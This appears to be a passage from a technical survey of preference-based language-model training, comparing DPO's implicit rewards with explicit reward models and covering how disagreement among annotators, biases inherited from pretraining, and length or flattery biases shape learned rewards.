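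The separate KL term fixes a weakness of DPO. With one label per pair, the first term alone would push the rejected response's probability to zero. The KL term grows without limit as that happens, so the optimum is finite and still depends on the reference model. In a simulation with three responses and ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO with a small $\lambda$ converged to those values, while DPO and IPO converged to a single response. When Hu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of assistant answers, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4.

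### Training for too long

If the loss has no finite minimum, the final policy depends on when training stops. Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) can explain why models trained with DPO still resemble their reference models. Neither appears in the derivation of DPO, so a policy that depends on them need not be optimal for any reward the annotators expressed.

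In two experiments, models trained with DPO got worse as training continued. Hong and colleagues evaluated their Mistral model five times per epoch (one pass through the training data) on a benchmark where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. Under DPO, the scores fell rapidly after the first epoch. Under EPA, they peaked at the end of the second epoch and then fell more slowly. Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on human comparisons. Under DPO, its answers became much longer as training went on, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell substantially. Under PRO, both length and win rate stayed close to their first values.

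RLHF can fail in the same way, when a policy exploits the errors of an explicit reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can keep separating the training pairs after new answers have started to get worse. Underdetermination is probably not the only cause. Guo and colleagues expected KTO to avoid underdetermination because it trains on individually labelled responses, yet the average length of its answers grew from 114 to 236 and its win rate dropped by 6.6%. But KTO's loss shares DPO's tendency to push implicit rewards up without limit.

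## Does an implicit reward judge answers as well as a separate reward model?

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. They then differ only in the score, which is $w^\top h$ for the explicit model and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the implicit one. Yet in experiments, they often rank new answers differently. Researchers usually compare them by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score (guessing gives 50%).

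### An early comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model from three starting networks (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on each of three preference datasets. They tested every model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of network and training data.

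| Reward model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The two models did equally well on data similar to their training data. On other datasets, the explicit model had the higher average in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, though the implicit model did better on some individual tests. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the implicit model scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the explicit model scored 56.3%. When Gemma-2B was trained on either of the other two datasets, the explicit model scored six or seven points higher on RewardBench.

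The gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma-2B model already trained with DPO, had it write new answers, ranked them with either a separate reward model or the model's own implicit reward, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. After two rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

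Lin and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, training the explicit models for one epoch and the implicit ones for two, with different learning rates. They found a gap between the methods but couldn't determine its cause.

### When the wording changes

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained each one on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with the same loss, learning rate and number of epochs for both kinds of reward. Both kinds fit the training pairs almost perfectly. For three of the test sets, GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Three other test sets contained math or code. The table shows average accuracy over the six models.

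| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on all four versions of UltraFeedback, while the implicit models did as well or better on math and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because rewording lowered the scores of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more than the implicit models'. The explicit models were also already ahead on the original responses. Razin and colleagues explain that held-out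 responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words, so even the ordinary test involves a change in wording.

This may also explain why Lin and colleagues, in contrast, found no gap on familiar data. Their training sets had between 22,000 and 340,000 comparisons, and so covered many more ways of phrasing things.

The evidence is much stronger when the models learn from math. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, and both kinds scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's math problems, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The implicit models did better on code, 74.0% to 60.4%.

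Strangely, implicit models trained on chat did much better on RewardBench math (73.7%) than those trained on math, so their advantage in a new domain probably doesn't come from greater mathematical ability. They may have learned to rely on a feature of the text that happens to correlate with correct solutions in this test. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Hidden states and tokens

To find out why wording matters, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training update changes the reward of a response that isn't in the training pair. They held the hidden states fixed, so that only the final layer could learn. For an explicit reward model, an update on a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ by

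$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the usual weight $\sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words of $\bar y$ affect this change only through the hidden state, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

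In an implicit reward model, the final layer has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If responses are one token long, an update changes only the rows for the two tokens in the training pair. Suppose an annotator prefers "yes" to "no", and we want to know how each model ranks "sure" against "never" after training on that pair. The table assumes that the explicit model starts with all weights at zero, that $\eta$ and $\beta$ are 1, and that the hidden state of the prompt has length 1. The weight $g$ starts at 0.5.

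| Answer | Hidden state after reading it | Change in explicit reward | Change in logit of implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | (1, 0) | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| no (rejected) | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| sure | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 0 |
| never | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |

The explicit model now scores "sure" 1.6 higher than "never", although neither word was in the training data. The implicit model still scores them equally. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, however long it trains. The explicit model's final layer approaches the direction that separates chosen from rejected hidden states by the widest margin, and the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. If the hidden states don't reflect meaning, the explicit model's accuracy on new pairs may be no better than chance.

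With longer responses, an implicit reward can move the wrong way, because the softmax makes tokens compete for probability at each position. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. If an update raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1, the log probability of "sure" falls by about 0.04, although "sure" means the same as "yes". Words compete more when they are more interchangeable. Similar competition contributes to likelihood displacement.

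The theory assumes fixed hidden states, but in the experiments all the parameters could change. In the simplest experiment, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still preferred agreement 100% of the time, but the implicit models did so only 2% of the time.

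This result is much worse than guessing, probably in part because of the choice of paraphrases. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My". In the training data, half of the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones begin with that word. A model that had learned to make "My" a less likely opening would make this mistake. The experiment clearly shows that implicit rewards can depend on individual tokens, but rewording does not typically reduce accuracy to 2%.

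Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden states from the whole response, while an explicit reward model uses only the last one. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap remained when an explicit model averaged all the hidden states and when an implicit model left out the reference.

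The reward models described earlier, which judge an answer by the probability of "Yes", were trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They scored 71.4% on the original test responses and averaged 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, compared with 60.2% for the implicit models. Their reward is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every response, and the response itself is part of the input. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using a language model's output layer.

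### Is generating harder than judging?

A rival explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model is also a policy. Finding a good answer is often harder than checking one, as with the prime factors of a large number, and a model that has to learn both might judge less accurately than one that only has to check.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give a related explanation for why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. They first prove that fitting a reward model and training a policy on it, as RLHF does, leads to the same result as fitting the policy directly, as DPO does, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and optimization is perfect. The policy's new samples can't add information about human preferences, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons DPO uses.

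Their experiments on summarization nevertheless found a difference. They trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs as a DPO policy, drew 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This online version beat ordinary DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy that ordinary DPO had already trained, without any new human judgments. Nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely improved the results, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from extra samples making optimization easier.

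Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward is a simpler function than the best policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the goal without going through a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. If networks need less data to learn simple functions, the reward model will be fairly accurate. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because it doesn't show how large a network has to be to write the summaries.

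They also compared reward models directly and found that explicit models were the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by implicit models without a reference and then ordinary DPO models. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because implicit models have to learn something more complex, but Razin and colleagues dispute that part of the argument.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never produces a correct answer. The policy can always achieve a margin of at least $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model answers a hard problem correctly once in a trillion attempts, and a policy makes every correct answer three times as likely and every incorrect answer very slightly less likely. The implicit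 reward of every correct answer then exceeds that of every incorrect one by at least $\beta \log 3$, so the accuracy is 100%, but the policy still answers correctly only three times in a trillion.

This proves only that such a policy exists, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training finds one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking whether a proposed route follows existing connections is easy, but no known method finds such routes quickly in all large networks. Each prompt described a network of 10 points, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested them on 200 more.

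| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model judged slightly better than the explicit one, yet its policy produced no valid route for any training or test network. The model could therefore judge almost perfectly without being able to generate routes reliably, which is enough to refute the claim that judging with an implicit reward requires learning to generate. It may still have learned something about generating routes, because the policy had only one attempt per network. If a network has exactly one Hamiltonian cycle, a random ordering of its 10 points has a 1 in 181,440 chance of tracing it, since the route can start at any point and run in either direction. A policy 100 times better than random would still produce, on average, less than one valid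 route in 1,200 attempts.

The argument of Swamy and colleagues can still explain why RLHF and DPO produce different policies. The Hamiltonian-cycle policy is a DPO policy that ranks answers perfectly but can't write good ones, so it is of little use to someone who wants answers. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between generating and checking may contribute to the difference between trained policies, and add that dependence on particular tokens may contribute too. Implicit rewards may still need more data than explicit ones on some tasks where checking is easy, since the theorem doesn't cover how much data training needs and the experiment covers only one task.

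A model can rank answers well without being able to produce good ones, which also limits how much we can learn about its behavior from its implicit reward. The math judge that Yuan and colleagues trained with DPO is a less extreme case, since it ranked solutions well but solved few problems itself.

### Results from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Language models rewrote the original prompt four times, so that each version called for one of the four styles. A reward model must pick the response that fits each version.

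| Reward model | How it scores a response | Correct pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu-3-8B DPO model | log ratio | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | probability of a judgment token | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, endogenous reward | log probability of the response | 61.3% | 37.2% |

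The two Tulu models share a backbone, and the explicit one scored 7.3 points higher on pairs. Zhou and Li evaluated finished public models instead of training their own, so their comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues' comparison. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and the results might differ with text from real users. Still, the ordering agrees with the earlier studies, and the verifier's good result fits the finding that a model judges better when it reads the response as input.

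The log ratio may also score low because dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ removes information about which response fits the prompt. A chat model is more likely to write in a formal style if the prompt asks for one, so the raw probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ contains some of this information. But the same is true of the reference model, so the ratio keeps only what preference training changed, and that training may have had little to do with matching styles to prompts. The endogenous reward isn't divided by a reference probability, but it came from a different network, so these results can't confirm the explanation.

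Published scores for "implicit reward models" sometimes measure different quantities. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, uses DPO's log ratio but sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1$ when the reference model isn't available. The reward is then $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which can rank the same responses differently than the log ratio does. A benchmark that mixes the two formulas doesn't measure how well implicit rewards work in general.

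### Refining an explicit reward with an energy function

Explicit reward models make mistakes too. In the comparison by Zhou and Li, the best one chose the right response out of four only about half the time. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, try to correct such mistakes without retraining the reward model. Until now, our energy functions have ranked answers to a prompt. Theirs ranks possible scores for a single answer. If $e$ is the reward model's final hidden state for the answer and $r$ is a possible score, then

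$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)}$$

where $f$ is a small network, about 3% of the size of the reward model, and the energy is $-f$. (The $e$ that is raised to a power is the usual constant.)

They first run the existing reward model on its training pairs and discard the roughly 25% in which it prefers the response that people rejected. For each remaining response, the small network learns to distinguish the reward model's score, with a little noise added, from 768 random scores drawn around it. This method, noise-contrastive estimation, avoids calculating $Z$. To score a new answer, they start from the original score if it is between $-2$ and 2, and from a random number in that range otherwise. They then adjust this value in up to 50 small steps to make $f$ as large as possible.

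Lochab and Zhang say that this captures uncertainty in human preferences, but the training data contain little information about that uncertainty. The hidden state $e$ completely determines the original score, $w^\top e$. A small network that fit these scores perfectly would assign the highest likelihood to the original score and correct nothing, so any improvement has to come from an imperfect fit. One plausible source is the discarding of pairs that the reward model got wrong, which forces the small network to extrapolate from the pairs it got right. Consistent with this, discarding those pairs gave better results in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was weak.

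The table gives average scores on RewardBench and RMB, a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, before and after the refinement.

| Original reward model | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million parameters | 42.7 → 46.0 | 55.1 → 56.2 |
| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.8 → 41.1 | 58.2 → 59.1 |
| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.1 → 42.6 | 57.0 → 58.2 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.7 → 66.9 | 93.1 → 93.4 |

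The largest gain was 5.97 points, on pairs of harmful and harmless responses. But this only raised the smallest model from 52.1% to 58.1%, and guessing gives 50%. The same model got worse at ordinary chat, falling from 81.0% to 78.2%. The gains for the strong Skywork model are so small that they could be noise. The refinement seems to help weak reward models but do little for strong ones.

Lochab and Zhang also used the smallest reward model to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and judged the policy's answers with a much larger reward model. Answer quality eventually declined under every method, but with the refined scores it peaked higher and began to decline later than with the original scores or with averages of several reward models.

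## Where do learned rewards get their preferences?

In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons, so the annotators' choices can't explain the difference.

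### The pretrained model

A reward model starts out as a language model with a new final layer, so its scores depend on hidden states that formed during pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured how far values carry over from pretraining. The researchers tested ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Each model scored many words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers then summarized how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two list contains words about agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty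 and sanctity.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, which would not happen if the models scored certain words highly regardless of the prompt. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Llama models favored agency only relative to the Gemma models, since both families favored communion words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

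The results for the moral foundations are less convincing. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both prompts, so those differences may have little to do with approval.

Christian and colleagues also looked for this pattern in language models. They found it in the log probabilities of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They then computed an implicit reward from the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, with Llama as the policy and Gemma as the reference model. KL-regularized training on this reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody carried out such training, so the reward only describes how the two models differ.

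The raw log ratio works badly in practice because tokens that neither model would ever output can have enormous ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac12 (p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose a junk token has probability $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other, while "Freedom" has 0.1 and 0.5. The log ratios are 6.9 and 1.6, so the junk token ranks first. The weighted scores are about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and 0.48, so "Freedom" ranks first. The weighted score measures how visibly the two models' answers differ, but it is no longer a reward for which Llama is optimal. To check that the score detects a known change, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, and all ten ranked at the top.

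For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. When the researchers repeated this for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, kept the loss and all settings the same, and varied the data. They used either 77,000 comparisons from one collection or 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from another that did not overlap with it. They scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With the first collection, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training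 and then persisted. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to weaken the inherited gap.

More training data did not always eliminate the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion more than one built on Gemma did, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. Public Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed markedly, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

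The figure of 100,000 probably depends on the question. Preference datasets mostly contain full answers to practical requests, so they provide little evidence about whether "love" is a better one-word answer than "freedom". The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and may leave more of the original model intact than full training would.

In DPO, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so any initial leaning toward "Love" from pretraining cancels out of the log ratio but remains in the policy. In RLHF, pretraining can influence the policy through both the reward model and the reference model in the KL penalty.

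### One score for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

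Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each pair of answers appears equally often in the data.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most people prefer X to Y, but Y gets the higher reward. This happens because the loss is minimized only when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate, so an answer with a higher observed average (its Borda count) must get a higher reward. The fitted rewards predict that Y beats X 58% of the time and Z 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 70%, which matches Y's observed average.

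The ranking of X and Y depends on Z, although Z is nobody's first choice. If the developer had never sampled Z, X's reward would be 0.41 higher than Y's. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this sensitivity to which answers are sampled is a particular problem for language models, because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. They also note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats, and X comes first.

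Annotators who understand this can exploit it. If the 60% falsely ranked Y last, the Borda counts would be 60% for X, 50% for Z and 40% for Y, and X, their preferred option, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that preference learning gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The result also applies to direct methods. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that with enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by Borda count, and that IPO uses the Borda count itself as its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short summaries, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. On average, long and short summaries each earn 1.33 and medium ones earn 1. But if everyone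 always chooses the summary they like better, medium wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the others, and its fitted reward is 0.69 higher than theirs. If users have the same preferences but choose with Bradley-Terry noise, medium wins only 50.3% of the time and its lead nearly disappears.

The same thing can happen with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. The Borda count put the third of the four options first, although that option was the second or third choice of each political group. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A modest shift in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

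A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users are well-off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Leaving the grants out helps this majority a little and hurts the minority a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The learned ranking of answers is still correct if disagreement affects all answers equally, for example as random noise with the same distribution for each answer. Average reward isn't obviously the right target, since it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

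Hidden context can also come from the labeling instructions. In one well-known dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each group's choices and on the full dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness | Variation explained by the answer |
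|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 89% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 77% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 53% |

The last column comes from a version of the reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The figure drops to 53% for the pooled data, which correctly indicates that something outside the text was affecting the labels. In another version, judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the share of harmful answers scored above safe ones from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment is good evidence that pooling criteria does harm, but it doesn't specifically confirm the Borda result, because many ways of averaging the criteria would produce a similar compromise.

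Recent proposals mostly collect more information about each annotator. With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the full mix of preferences under some assumptions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a few basic reward functions from the whole population, then learns a short list of weights for each annotator from very few comparisons.

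Such information helps direct methods less. Shirali and colleagues consider the best case, in which every type of user labels every pair. One loss does lead to the policy with the best average reward (minus the KL penalty), but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the others. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which gives up DPO's main advantage.

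### Length, confidence and flattery

Reward models also respond to surface features that accompany good answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on math answers of different lengths. The oldest model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

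Some of these preferences match what people choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with those of human judges. The models' preference for structured answers, such as lists, differed from the judges' by only about 15%, but their preferences for vague answers and for jargon differed by more than 50%. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common, and the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Rewarding agreement with the user may therefore partly reward correct answers.

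Removing one of these biases can strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Putting numbers into their simplest model shows why. Suppose that in the reference model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confident wording and 0.3 with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. A flawed reward gives 1 point per standard deviation of length, 0.5 per standard deviation of confidence and 1 per standard deviation of accuracy. If the features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy changes their averages as follows, in standard deviations.

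| Feature | With the length reward | Without the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.05 | +0.05 |
| Confidence | 0 | +0.50 |
| Accuracy | +1.30 | +1.00 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both columns. In the first column, the reward for length offsets it, because long answers tend to be less confident. Removing the length reward also removes some accuracy, because length partly indicated accuracy.

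Their length-penalty experiment, mentioned earlier, followed this pattern. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. However, the reward model was one of the recent ones Fein and colleagues tested, so it may already have penalized length. The experiment shows that the length penalty had a side effect, but perhaps not that correcting a real bias toward long answers would have one.

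Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that removes the overall correlation between length and reward. On one benchmark, the average correlation across five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But after the correction, the four newer models favored shorter answers among those to the same prompt. Only reward differences between answers to the same prompt affect the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

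They extend the argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the flawed reward. Subtracting a length term from this reward defines a new optimal policy, which can again shift toward confidence. Their proof that scores on a fixed set of texts can't detect this shift also holds for DPO, as long as adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the scores, as is the case with rankings.

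Most length corrections for DPO instead change the loss and retrain the model. The new implicit reward may not equal the old one minus a length term, so the proof doesn't directly apply. We can still compare the two trained policies' answers for changes in confidence, flattery and accuracy without calculating either reward. The paper's training experiment used an explicit reward model, so the extension to DPO is mathematical and hasn't been tested.

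A more ambitious approach tries to remove biases without naming them in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the hidden state into two parts, calculate the reward from one, and train the other to hold information that doesn't predict people's choices. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if annotators tend to choose longer answers, length does predict their choices, so the loss favors keeping information about length in the part that determines the reward.

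### Which parts are human preferences?

The reward gaps most likely to reflect human preferences are those between answers that many annotators compared and mostly agreed on. If the network fits their choices well, such a gap reflects how often those people chose one answer over the other, whether they judged by reward or by regret. Some of these may be choices they wouldn't defend on reflection. If annotators like lists, a reward for lists reflects a human preference, even if the developer considers it a bias.

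Even when all annotators agree, a learned reward may not match their preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. An implicit reward may also fail to reflect the preference when an answer is reworded.

When annotators disagree, the fitted rewards may rank the answers in an order that no annotator holds, even though each comparison records one annotator's preference. In the example with X, Y and Z, that order is Y, X, Z. It is more accurate to describe such a ranking as the result of a vote, and to state who voted and on which answers.

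There is the least reason to attribute the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" to the annotators, because it changes with the base model while their choices stay the same. One way to test this for other preferences is to train reward models from several base models on the same comparisons and see which preferences they share. The test can rule out annotators as the source of a preference more easily than it can confirm them, since base models learn from similar text and may share biases that no annotator expressed.

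## Can the reward behind a finished model be reconstructed in practice?

Training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons requires those comparisons, but an outside auditor usually has only the finished model and perhaps the model its developers started from. If the auditor can read both models' probabilities, they can easily calculate the implicit reward, though it may differ from the reward the developers used. If the auditor can only collect outputs, they must learn a reward from samples. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on models whose training history they knew.

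### Adding a log ratio to another model

The log ratio fits the two models it came from by construction, so a real test has to involve something new, such as a third model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested the steering method mentioned earlier, which applies a small model's log ratio to a large base model:

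$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the small model is optimal for some reward, the formula gives the optimal policy for the same reward and $\beta$ with the large model as the reference. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. If a large base model gives the answers probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the formula changes these to 4%, 17% and 78%. RLHF on the large model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would have the same target distribution.

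In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) did an equivalent calculation with logits. They subtracted the logits of the base version of Llama-2-7B from those of the chat version and added the difference to the logits of larger base models. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base plus 7B difference | 70B chat |
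|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Math word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
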